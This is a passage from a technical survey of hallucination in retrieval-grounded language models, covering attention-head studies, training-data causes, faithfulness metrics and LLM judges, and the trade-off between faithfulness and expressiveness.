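Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied the competition between retrieved passages and the model's stored knowledge in Llama-2-7B-chat, using answers that human annotators had checked against the retrieved documents. They gave each attention head an external context score, which measures how similar the model's internal representation of the token being written is to those of the 10 per cent of passage tokens that the head attends to most. They gave each MLP sublayer a parametric knowledge score, which uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the sublayer changes the model's provisional prediction.

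For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average context score was lower in hallucinated answers than in faithful ones. The later MLP sublayers changed the prediction more in hallucinated answers. Both results fit the explanation, but the scores are indirect. A faithful answer will usually resemble its source, so almost any head that attends to relevant text should give it a higher context score. The parametric score counts every change a sublayer makes, whether or not it comes from a stored fact.

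Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the attention patterns of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late MLP sublayers by ten. Both changes reduced the likelihood of faithful answers more than the same changes to nearby heads and sublayers did. This is causal evidence that these components affect faithful writing, but weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations, because a tenfold increase is far outside the model's normal operation.

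They also checked which text the heads attended to when the model hallucinated. In 77.5 per cent of cases, GPT-4o judged that the most-attended part of the document contained the information that exposed the error. The model had apparently located the right text but failed to use it. Wu and colleagues instead found heads attending to an uninformative first token. The difference may come from the tasks, since finding a needle in up to 50,000 tokens is harder than finding a fact in a few retrieved paragraphs.

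A detector that combines the two scores ranked a hallucinated answer above a faithful one about 75 per cent of the time for Llama-2-7B. A companion method, AARF, strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late MLP sublayers when the hallucination score is high. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful overall.

### Masking the retrieval heads on purpose

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, masked retrieval heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct and measured the effect on a range of tasks. These are percentages of correct answers:

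| Task | No masking | 10 retrieval heads masked | 10 random heads masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Natural Questions, no passage | 29.0 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| MemoTrap | 65.9 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

Masking ten retrieval heads lowered scores by about 18 points on NQ-Swap but only 5 on ordinary passages, probably because the model can often answer from memory when the passage is true. Masking hardly affected scores on questions without a passage, so these heads seem to specialise in using the prompt. Scores on MemoTrap did not fall, which suggests that resisting a familiar phrase depends on other parts of the network.

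DeCoRe, short for decoding by contrasting retrieval heads, uses the damaged model as a guide to what to avoid. At each step it runs the model with and without masking and gives token v a probability proportional to

p_base(v)^(1 + α) / p_masked(v)^α.

Suppose the normal model gives 60 per cent to 1990, the date in the altered album passage, and 40 per cent to 1986, while the masked model gives 20 per cent to 1990 and 80 per cent to 1986. With α = 1, the scores are 0.36/0.2 = 1.8 for 1990 and 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 for 1986, so 1990 ends up with 90 per cent. In the main version of the method, α equals the entropy of the normal model's prediction, so the correction is stronger when that prediction is more uncertain.

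The method raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MemoTrap from 65.9 to 74.1 per cent. The gain on NQ-Swap was smaller, and accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed. Gema and colleagues attribute such gains to steering the output away from that of a model that hallucinates. That explanation fits NQ-Swap but not MemoTrap, where masking even 70 retrieval heads left the score within three points of the original.

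### Heads that change sides

Later causal work has made it harder to sort attention heads into one group that draws on the passage and another that draws on memory. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in the small model Gemma-2b. Removing one head raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13 when the passage was a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the passage was a coherent false paragraph. The effect of removal reversed in this way for two of the four most influential heads.

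Li and colleagues also found that helpful interventions can cancel each other out. When the passage was coherent but false, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best head raised this to 0.12 and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

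The paper's method, JuICE, tries to avoid this problem by running the model twice. It first selects a few attention heads whose effect is consistent across different kinds of conflict and records their outputs in a normal run. In the second run, it adds scaled copies of those outputs. This could almost completely reverse the model's preference for the passage, even when the false passage was coherent.

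Stored knowledge can also compete with images. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examined models given images that contradict their stored knowledge. Strengthening the attention heads that favoured stored knowledge and weakening those that favoured the image raised the share of answers based on stored knowledge to 74 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT. Suppressing the selected heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on ordinary visual tasks, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the image and stored knowledge conflict.

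Fouilhé and colleagues converted the residual stream into token probabilities after each layer to see when the network settles on an answer. In every model family they tested, the gap between the passage's answer and the memorised one became decisive only in the second half of the network. The study observed this pattern without intervening on the network, but the result is consistent with the role that Sun and colleagues found for late MLP sublayers.

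### What the training data teaches

A model can also learn from its training examples that a reply can depart from the passage. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited three collections of human dialogue in which people chatted with a source text in front of them. Two linguists read 200 replies from each collection. They counted a reply as hallucinated if the source text did not support all of it, even if the reply was true or a personal opinion.

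The researchers then trained three models on the collections and had the same linguists judge the output. GPT-2 received the passage and the conversation as plain text. DoHA processes the two separately, and CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with added control codes that steer it towards objective, supported replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported:

| Collection | Humans | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
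| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

More than half of the hallucinated content in the human responses consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which are natural in a chat, so the human figures are not rates of lying or error. But training rewards a model just as much for reproducing an unsupported remark as for reproducing a supported one, and a model has no personal experiences to report.

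On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0 per cent of GPT-2's replies had no support at all, compared with 19.7 per cent of the human replies it was trained to imitate. (The paper's text gives the increase as 19.2 points, but that is the rise in wholly and partly unsupported replies together.) Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase, including random sampling and errors that build on earlier errors, but did not test them separately.

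CTRL's hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was less than half of GPT-2's, but 42 per cent of its replies were supported by the passage but uncooperative, compared with 8.5 per cent of human replies. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied large chunks of the passage without fitting them to the conversation.

FaithDial, the collection of rewritten dialogues, corrects the training examples instead. Its workers rewrote replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, and could also edit the user's message when a rewritten reply no longer fitted the dialogue. The resulting examples are faithful to the source without copying it.

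Question-answering models can learn to ignore passages in a similar way. Longpre and colleagues found that the less often the training passages contained the answer, the more the model later relied on memory. Adding swapped passages to the training set cut the memorisation ratio from 27.1 to 1.9 per cent on new questions with familiar answers. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9 to 40.0 per cent. However, accuracy on the training questions fell by 6 points.

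Post-training still changes how often recent models give the memorised answer, but the direction varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Ministral-3 Instruct models gave it 20.9 percentage points more often than their base versions, while Reasoning models from the same family gave it 5.0 points less often. For Qwen3, post-training lowered the rate by 12.7 points.

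## How faithfulness is measured

Checking whether a model followed its passage is easy when the answer is a single name or date. On NQ-Swap, for example, a program only has to look for the swapped answer in the output. A conversational reply has no single correct wording, so researchers need measures that compare free text with a passage.

For example, a model might read the passage "Madonna released the album *True Blue* in 1986 and the album *Ray of Light* in 1998" and reply, "*True Blue* came out in 1986. It includes 'Papa Don't Preach'. *Ray of Light* followed in 1996." The passage supports the date of *True Blue*, does not mention the song and contradicts the date of *Ray of Light*. The song is on *True Blue*, so a checker that relied on its own knowledge would accept the sentence about it, but a measure of faithfulness should not.

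### Similarity to the passage

BERT-Precision measures how closely the words of a reply resemble words in the passage. A program runs both texts through BERT, a small language model that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its sentence. For each token in the reply, the program finds the most similar token in the passage. The score is the average of these best matches:

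P = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, kⱼ).

Here a₁ to aₙ are the vectors of the reply's tokens, the kⱼ are the vectors of the passage's tokens, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose the six words of "*Ray of Light* followed in 1996" have best matches of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.92 and 0.85 (made-up figures). The average is 0.87. The wrong year lowers it only slightly, because BERT gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways, such as two different years. Correcting the year to 1998 might raise the last match to 0.95 and the average to 0.89. Leaving the year wrong but using the passage's verb, "released", might instead raise the 0.60 to 0.95 and the average to 0.93. So a copied phrase with a false date can score higher than a correct sentence in the model's own words.

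A reply that repeats the passage word for word scores exactly 1. A friendly question at the end lowers the score, because its words have no counterpart in the passage. Omissions don't lower it, because the score is an average over only the words in the reply.

The effect appears in Yang and colleagues' tests of eleven decoding methods on FaithDial with Llama2-7B-chat. CAD and CoDe tied for the highest BERT-Precision, at 67.0 per cent, but CAD scored lowest of the eleven for using the passage in its own words. With Llama-3.1-8B, CAD scored higher than CoDe on BERT-Precision, by 72.5 to 71.7, but CoDe scored slightly higher on two other measures of faithfulness.

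### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It takes the passage and the reply as input and returns a score between 0 and 1. Because it processes the two texts together, it can learn that 1996 and 1998 are incompatible, even if their vectors are similar.

Dziri and colleagues trained one such classifier, FaithCritic, on FaithDial. Workers had rewritten 79.1 per cent of the original replies, so many passages come with both an unfaithful reply and a faithful rewrite, and these pairs make good training material. FaithCritic set a new record on BEGIN, an earlier collection of replies that people had labelled for faithfulness.

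A good classifier should give the Madonna reply a low score. But the score covers the whole reply, so a user can't tell which sentences lowered it. The classifier may also treat questions and expressions of sympathy as unsupported.

The company Vectara runs a public leaderboard using HHEM, a detector with the same kind of output. Each model summarises a fixed set of articles, which Vectara keeps private, and HHEM scores every summary from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries below that threshold. A summary with one wrong figure counts the same as one that is mostly invented if both score below 0.5.

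### Checking claims one at a time

A checker can find which parts of a reply are wrong by splitting it into claims and verifying each one. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made this approach widely known. It breaks a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then reports the percentage supported by a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The same procedure measures faithfulness when the trusted source is the passage the reply is based on.

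The passage supports one of the three claims in the Madonna reply, so the reply scores 33 per cent. The score depends on the number of claims as well as the number of errors. If the model added that *True Blue* is an album and that Madonna released it, the score would rise to three out of five, or 60 per cent, even though the same two errors remained.

Splitting can cause errors too. A checker can't verify "It includes 'Papa Don't Preach'" without first replacing "It" with the album's title. Other claims depend on several parts of the passage. The passage supports the statement that *Ray of Light* came out twelve years after *True Blue*, but the checker has to find both dates and subtract to confirm it.

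Checking every claim with a large model is expensive, because one reply may need dozens of calls. *MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, presents a cheaper checker with 770 million parameters. The researchers had GPT-4 construct realistic, hard-to-spot factual errors, and trained the small model to check each fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that merges earlier datasets for this task, the small model was as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost.

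Later detectors still miss many errors on harder material. Wizwand's online table *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists results from March 2026 on a set of labelled answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
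| Vectara | 100 | 26.9 |
| MetaQA | 94.1 | 21.6 |
| Lettuce | 92.1 | 23.3 |
| RT4CHART | 84.5 | 71.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3 | 14.3 |

If 30 of 100 answers contained a hallucination, a detector with Vectara's recall would flag only 8, so the measured hallucination rate would be 8% instead of 30%, even though every flag was correct. RT4CHART would find about 22 of the 30, but with more false alarms. Wizwand only compiles these figures, so they are a rough guide rather than a controlled comparison.

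### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also check faithfulness if the prompt contains the passage, the reply and grading instructions. Some researchers ask the model for a rating. Yang and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1 score five decoding methods' replies to 200 prompts from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Other researchers ask for a yes or no. Yang and colleagues also used HalluJudge, a language model specialised for judging dialogue, which gives the percentage of replies it classifies as faithful.

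These are the scores, in per cent, that four decoding methods received from three measures on the same FaithDial test:

| Method | BERT-Precision | FaithCritic | HalluJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k sampling | 56.8 | 21.8 | 75.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 60.9 | 28.5 | 86.9 |
| CAD | 67.0 | 32.1 | 90.4 |
| CoDe | 67.0 | 32.4 | 90.8 |

The three measures rank the methods almost identically but give very different estimates of how faithful the replies are. Llama2-7B-chat might seem usually unfaithful from its FaithCritic score alone, but usually faithful from its HalluJudge score alone. FaithCritic's figure is an average entailment score and HalluJudge's is a share of replies, but this difference does not explain a gap of nearly 60 points, so neither number is safe to read as a rate of faithful replies.

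The metrics also agree less on rankings when the underlying model changes. With greedy decoding, Mistral-7B scores lower than Llama2-7B-chat on FaithCritic (21.8 against 28.5) but higher on HalluJudge (89.8 against 86.9).

Five annotators compared replies to 200 FaithDial prompts and rated CoDe as significantly more faithful than every baseline, including CAD, but the automatic scores for CoDe and CAD differ by less than half a point. The automatic measures may have missed real errors in CAD's replies, or the annotators may have rated CoDe as more faithful because its replies were more pleasant to read. The annotators' agreement with one another was only moderate.

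FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, applies model judges to longer documents. Each of its 1,719 prompts combines a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). In one, a user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for human window washers. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000, and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The researchers excluded tasks that need creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge.

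A judge model reads the whole exchange and approves an answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The Madonna reply would fail even if it contained only one error. The tested model's score is the percentage of its answers that pass, averaged over several judges. Jacovi and colleagues call this a factuality score, but it measures faithfulness, because a true statement from outside the document counts as an error.

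In one of their prompts, the judge must label each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, give a reason and, where relevant, quote the document. In the prompt's example, the context is that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The judge must be strict and may use its own knowledge only when that knowledge is truly trivial. The claim about "Papa Don't Preach" is therefore unsupported even if the judge has detailed knowledge of the album.

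### How often judges are wrong

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each judge on about 400 answers that people had labelled. For Gemini and GPT-4o they chose the sentence-by-sentence prompt above, and for Claude they chose one that directs attention to individual spans of text. The table compares each judge's chosen prompt with one that asks for a single verdict on the whole answer.

| Judge | Prompt | Unfaithful answers approved (%) | Faithful answers rejected (%) |
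| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole answer | 95.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chosen | 56.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | Whole answer | 93.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | Chosen | 32.3 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whole answer | 72.6 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chosen | 45.2 | 11.3 |

When asked for a single verdict, Gemini and GPT-4o approved almost everything. With better prompts, the judges caught many more errors, but each still approved between a third and just over half of the unfaithful answers. Making a judge stricter also makes it reject more faithful answers. Telling Claude to double-check its labels cut the share of unfaithful answers it approved to 25.8 per cent, but it then rejected 48.8 per cent of the faithful ones.

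Plain accuracy hides this problem. About 87 per cent of the test answers were faithful, so a judge that approved everything would be right as often as Gemini with its best prompt. The researchers therefore chose prompts by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for faithful answers and the F1 for unfaithful ones. The judge that approves everything has a macro-F1 of about 47 per cent, while the three chosen combinations get 70 to 71.

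The error rates explain much of the disagreement between judges. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's answers are really faithful. Gemini would approve 94.8 per cent of those and 56.5 per cent of the rest, so the model's score would be

0.80 × 94.8 + 0.20 × 56.5 = 87 per cent.

The same calculation gives 80 per cent with Claude as the judge and 73 per cent with GPT-4o. When the three judges graded GPT-4o's own answers to the public prompts, they approved 86.7, 79.2 and 71.7 per cent. The close match between the calculated and actual rates is partly luck and doesn't establish that the true figure is 80 per cent, but it shows that judges can differ by 15 points on the same answers purely because some are more lenient.

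Models used as judges also favour their own outputs. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23 per cent higher on average than those of other models, so the team uses several judges from different companies. Averaging the judges' scores reduces this bias but doesn't catch errors that all of them miss.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts, replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 51 per cent of the unfaithful answers and rejected 17 per cent of the faithful ones. For GPT-5, the figures are 32 and 27 per cent. Both have a macro-F1 of about 65, better than the 53 to 60 for the three old judges on the same answers with the old prompt. However, a judge that approved every answer would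 match the human labels more often than either new judge.

The HalluHard judge agreed with people more often than either of these. It checks one claim at a time against the cited source, which is easier than finding the one bad sentence in a long, mostly good answer.

### Short and evasive answers

On their own, these measures check only what an answer contains, not what it leaves out. If the Madonna reply consisted only of its opening sentence, "*True Blue* came out in 1986", it would score 100 per cent on claim checking because its only claim is supported. "Madonna has released albums" would get the same score, though it wouldn't help anyone who asked for a date.

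Length matters most when a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 3 claims passes 86 per cent of the time and an answer with 20 claims only 36 per cent. A model can therefore raise its score by writing shorter answers, even if each claim is no more likely to be supported.

Counting only errors can also favour uninformative answers in tests without a passage. Monperrus counted the errors that models made when writing about his life. GPT-5.1 stated two incorrect facts. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure with his name, which he accepts as correct, since he isn't a public figure. Qwen's reply would rank above GPT-5.1's by this measure, although it contains no biographical information.

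FACTS Grounding adds a separate check for evasion. Judge models decide whether each answer addresses the request, and an answer that does not is scored as inaccurate even if it is faithful to the source. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the report but gives no reasons, so it should not pass.

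In the original version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges rejected it. Excluding ineligible answers lowered models' scores by 1 to 5 per cent and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Jacovi and colleagues chose the unanimous rule to keep the benchmark mainly a test of faithfulness and exclude only the worst evasions.

The rule probably lets most evasive answers through. On 450 answers with human labels, the individual judges missed between 63 and 81 per cent of the inadequate ones. GPT-4o caught 19 per cent, and since its vote was necessary, the panel could not catch more than that. These figures assume that the published error rates treat an inadequate answer as the "positive" case. If they instead treat an adequate answer as positive, the panel would have disqualified at least 17 per cent of adequate answers, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect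 on scores. The check therefore discourages blatant evasion but does little to prevent answers that are merely thin.

A stricter solution is to specify in advance what a good answer must contain. Cheng and colleagues do this in FACTS Multimodal, a companion benchmark of questions about images. For each question, people list relevant facts and mark the essential ones. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong position and colour for the artist's signature.

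Scoring the two requirements separately shows differences in style that would be lost in a single score. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7 against 59.9 per cent), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7 against 58.8 per cent). But the lists take a lot of human work, and the judge still has to decide whether an answer covers each fact. The judge's coverage scores had a rank correlation of only 0.64 with human raters' scores.

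### What the leaderboards report

The table gives selected FACTS Grounding scores from December 2025, with the new judges. The last column comes from another part of the same suite, in which models answer factual questions from memory. All figures are percentages, and most have a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
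| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. Knowing more did not make a model more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored 5 points lower on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on grounding while answering fewer than half as many questions from memory. Newer versions were not always better either. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

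The judges make too many errors for the scores to be read as true rates of faithfulness. If the error rates from the 320 test answers applied here, a perfectly faithful model would score only 78 per cent, because the judges wrongly reject so many good answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be close to the maximum. A model that was never faithful would score 42 per cent, yet o3 and o4 mini both score below that. So the error rates must differ from model to model, or the check for evasion lowered these two scores a good deal. Either way, a simple correction doesn't recover the true rates. Two of the top three models are also the judges, and even a small preference for their own answers could matter when the scores are this close.

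Changing the judges can shift a score more than changing the model. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a list of developer-reported scores, gives 87.8 per cent for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The released model scored 74.2 per cent on the same prompts with new judges. The preview and the release may differ slightly, but the stricter judges are the likelier reason for most of the drop. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are therefore not comparable, although both versions are called FACTS Grounding.

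Vectara's researchers have revised their method as well. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, were dissatisfied with the limits of detectors such as HHEM and built FaithJudge, a language model judge whose prompt includes examples of hallucinations that people have annotated. A conference poster on the project, *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), lists hallucination rates for models from 2024 and 2025. Three of them also appear in the FACTS results:

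| Model | Hallucination rate, FaithJudge (%) | Answers failing FACTS Grounding (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9 | 54.4 |

Both leaderboards put GPT-4.1 well behind the two Gemini models, but the failure rates on FACTS are about four to five times as high. FACTS has longer answers, more varied requests, different judges and a penalty for evasion, and the published figures don't separate the effects of these differences. Both leaderboards also use real documents, which seldom contradict what a model has learned. A model can therefore do well on either one and still answer from memory when a passage contradicts what it learned. Benchmarks such as FaithEval create these conflicts on purpose.

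## How expressiveness is measured and why grounding reduces it

A reply that recites its source passage scores highest for faithfulness, even if it ignores what the user said. Yang and colleagues therefore score expressiveness separately, with one automatic measure for each of its three parts: coherence (whether the reply responds to the user), creativity (whether it integrates the passage naturally), and diversity (whether it varies its language).

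### Diversity and coherence

Most diversity scores start from distinct-n, the number of different n-token sequences in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. "Madonna is a singer and Madonna is an actress" has nine words, seven of them different, so its distinct-1 is 7/9, or 0.78. Only one of its eight two-word sequences is a repeat, so its distinct-2 is 7/8, or 0.88. No three-word or four-word sequence repeats, so distinct-3 and distinct-4 are both 1. The diversity score is the geometric mean of the four values (the fourth root of their product), which is 0.91 here.

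Scores on real test sets are much lower. Yang and colleagues (2024) report a distinct-1 of 7.6 per cent for greedy decoding on Wizard of Wikipedia. A single short reply could hardly repeat itself that much, so the count must pool all the replies. The word "the" then counts once among the different words but adds to the total every time it appears, so the score falls as the text gets longer. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this by comparing the number of different tokens with the number expected at that length, and its version agrees better with human ratings. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead ranks each text against others with the same number of words.

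Diversity scores also depend on the test prompts. Llama2-7B-chat with greedy decoding scored 31.5 on the half of the Wizard of Wikipedia test set with familiar topics and 22.4 on the half with new ones, although the halves are almost the same size. That gap is larger than the gap between greedy decoding and top-k sampling on either half.

Diversity scores are hard to interpret even when the comparison is fair, because random words would score close to 1. A higher score can mean livelier writing or more mistakes. Distinct-n also can't detect replies that make the same point in different words. To look for those, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) turns each response into a vector that reflects its meaning and measures how spread out the vectors are.

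Coherence measures how similar the reply is in meaning to the conversation. The program converts each into a vector with SimCSE, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and takes the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A low score suggests that the reply has drifted off the subject, but a reply can score high without answering the user, since one that repeated the whole conversation would score 1.

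*Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) uses another proxy for how well a reply fits the conversation, which it calls specificity. This is the probability that a separate dialogue model, DialoGPT, assigns to the reply as the next turn. Short, bland phrases score well because they are likely to follow almost any message.

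### Copied fragments

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi introduced two measures of copying in *Newsroom* (2018), a collection of 1.3 million news summaries. To compute them, a program goes through the summary from the start. At each word, it looks for the longest run of words beginning there that also appears in the article. If it finds one, it records the run as a copied fragment and continues after it. Otherwise, it marks the word as new and moves to the next word.

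Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a copied fragment. Density gives more weight to long fragments by squaring their lengths. If the summary has n words and the fragments have lengths f₁, f₂ and so on, then

coverage = Σ fᵢ / n and density = Σ fᵢ² / n.

A ten-word summary that copies one three-word fragment and one four-word fragment from its source has a coverage of 7/10, or 0.7, and a density of (3² + 4²)/10, or 2.5.

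Yang and colleagues apply both measures to a reply and its passage. They take high coverage as a sign that the reply uses the passage and low density as a sign that it does so in its own way. Their creativity score combines the two:

creativity = coverage / √density.

Here are the scores for five possible 20-token answers:

| Overlap with the passage | Coverage | Density | Creativity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
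| Four copied runs of 4 tokens | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.45 |
| One copied run of 16 tokens | 0.80 | 12.80 | 0.22 |
| The whole answer copied | 1.00 | 20.00 | 0.22 |
| One shared word | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Eight shared words, none adjacent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The score is higher for four short runs of shared words than for one long one. But an answer copied in full scores the same as one that shares a single word with the passage, and an answer that shares eight scattered words scores highest. In the last two cases, the shared words could all be common ones like "the", "of" and "a".

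If an answer of n tokens contains k copied runs of L tokens each, its coverage is kL/n and its density is kL²/n. The score is coverage divided by the square root of density, which simplifies to √(k/n). It therefore doesn't depend on the length of the copied runs, only on how many there are relative to the length of the answer, so it can't show whether an answer used the passage. The score is undefined for an answer that shares no words with the passage, because coverage and density are both zero.

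The Madonna dialogue shows the same problem in real replies. These figures count whole words and ignore capitals and punctuation:

| Reply | Coverage | Density | Creativity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAD, which recites the album sentence | 0.97 | 33.1 | 0.17 |
| Greedy, with two titles from outside the passage | 0.42 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| CoDe, with four albums and a question | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.44 |

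The score rightly penalises CAD's recital heavily. But the greedy reply scores almost as high as CoDe's, partly because it mentions "Material Girl" and "American Pie", which are not in the passage and so break up the copying.

An error can even raise the score. The passage contains "*Ray of Light* (1998)", so a reply of just those words is one copied run of four and scores 0.50. Changing the year to 1984, which the passage gives for another album, splits the reply into runs of three and one and raises the score to 0.63. *Newsroom* warns more generally that words taken from a source can, when reordered, express ideas the source doesn't contain. Coverage and density are more informative when reported separately, as Yang and colleagues do in one of their charts.

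People can judge expressiveness directly, but their ratings depend on the question they are asked. To measure creativity, Yang and colleagues asked annotators which reply "delivers knowledge interestingly and encourages you to keep interacting". The second half favours replies that end with a question to the user.

### Evidence that the two goals conflict

Summarisation research has the clearest evidence that copying and faithfulness go together. *FEQA* (2020) reported that models made more factual errors the more they reworded the source. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) deliberately varied the amount of copying, using Gigaword, a dataset in which a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They sorted the training examples into quarters by coverage and trained a separate BART model on each. Three annotators judged each model's summaries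 of 200 articles, and the faithfulness score is the percentage of their votes for "faithful".

| Training examples | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter with least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Quarter with most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| All examples | 76.1 | 83.3 |

Ladhak and colleagues use the first four rows as a curve that shows how much faithfulness extra copying alone can provide. Loss truncation, which drops the training examples that a model predicts least well, raised faithfulness from 83.3 to 87.2 per cent, but it also raised coverage to 79.6 per cent. At that coverage, a straight line between the third and fourth quarters gives a faithfulness of 87.8 per cent, so training on examples with more copying would have done about as well. Studies that report only a gain in faithfulness can't rule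 out that it came from extra copying.

Chawla and colleagues tested the trade-off in dialogue by randomly removing words from either the passage or the conversation given to a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. With less of the conversation, the replies scored higher on entailment by the passage and lower on fit with the dialogue. With less of the passage, the reverse happened. These results are almost inevitable, because a model can't respond to a message it hasn't seen. The experiment is good evidence for the researchers' point that it is easy to raise either score by sacrificing the other, but weaker evidence that a model with both inputs intact has to choose between them.

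To study the effect of decoding, Yang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature and nucleus threshold in a 2024 paper. More randomness raised distinct-2 and reduced copying, but it lowered FaithCritic scores. Their 2025 paper includes a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, in which deterministic methods such as greedy decoding gave more faithful but less expressive replies than sampling. In the same pilot, replies written with a passage tended to be less expressive than those written without one.

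Grounding may make replies less expressive because copying is the easiest way to use a passage. Once a reply has reproduced a few words of the passage, the passage's next word is often by far the most likely continuation, so greedy decoding keeps copying. The 2024 paper suggests that the passage also draws the model's attention away from the conversation. Sampling can interrupt the copying by randomly choosing a less likely word, but that word may change a fact, such as a date.

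The effect is large in Llama2-7B-chat's results on FaithDial. Switching from greedy decoding to top-k sampling raised diversity from 31.4 to 36.2 but cut the share of replies that HalluJudge considered faithful from 86.9 to 75.3 per cent. Coherence barely changed, from 57.3 to 57.2. Compared with greedy decoding, CAD raised judged faithfulness to 90.4 per cent but lowered diversity to 29.2, coherence to 52.8 and creativity from 30.0 to 21.7.

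### How much of the conflict is inherent

The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the model. These are the changes in points when Yang and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to top-k sampling on FaithDial:

| Model | Diversity | Creativity | Judged faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | +4.8 | +4.5 | −11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.3 | +8.3 | −5.1 |
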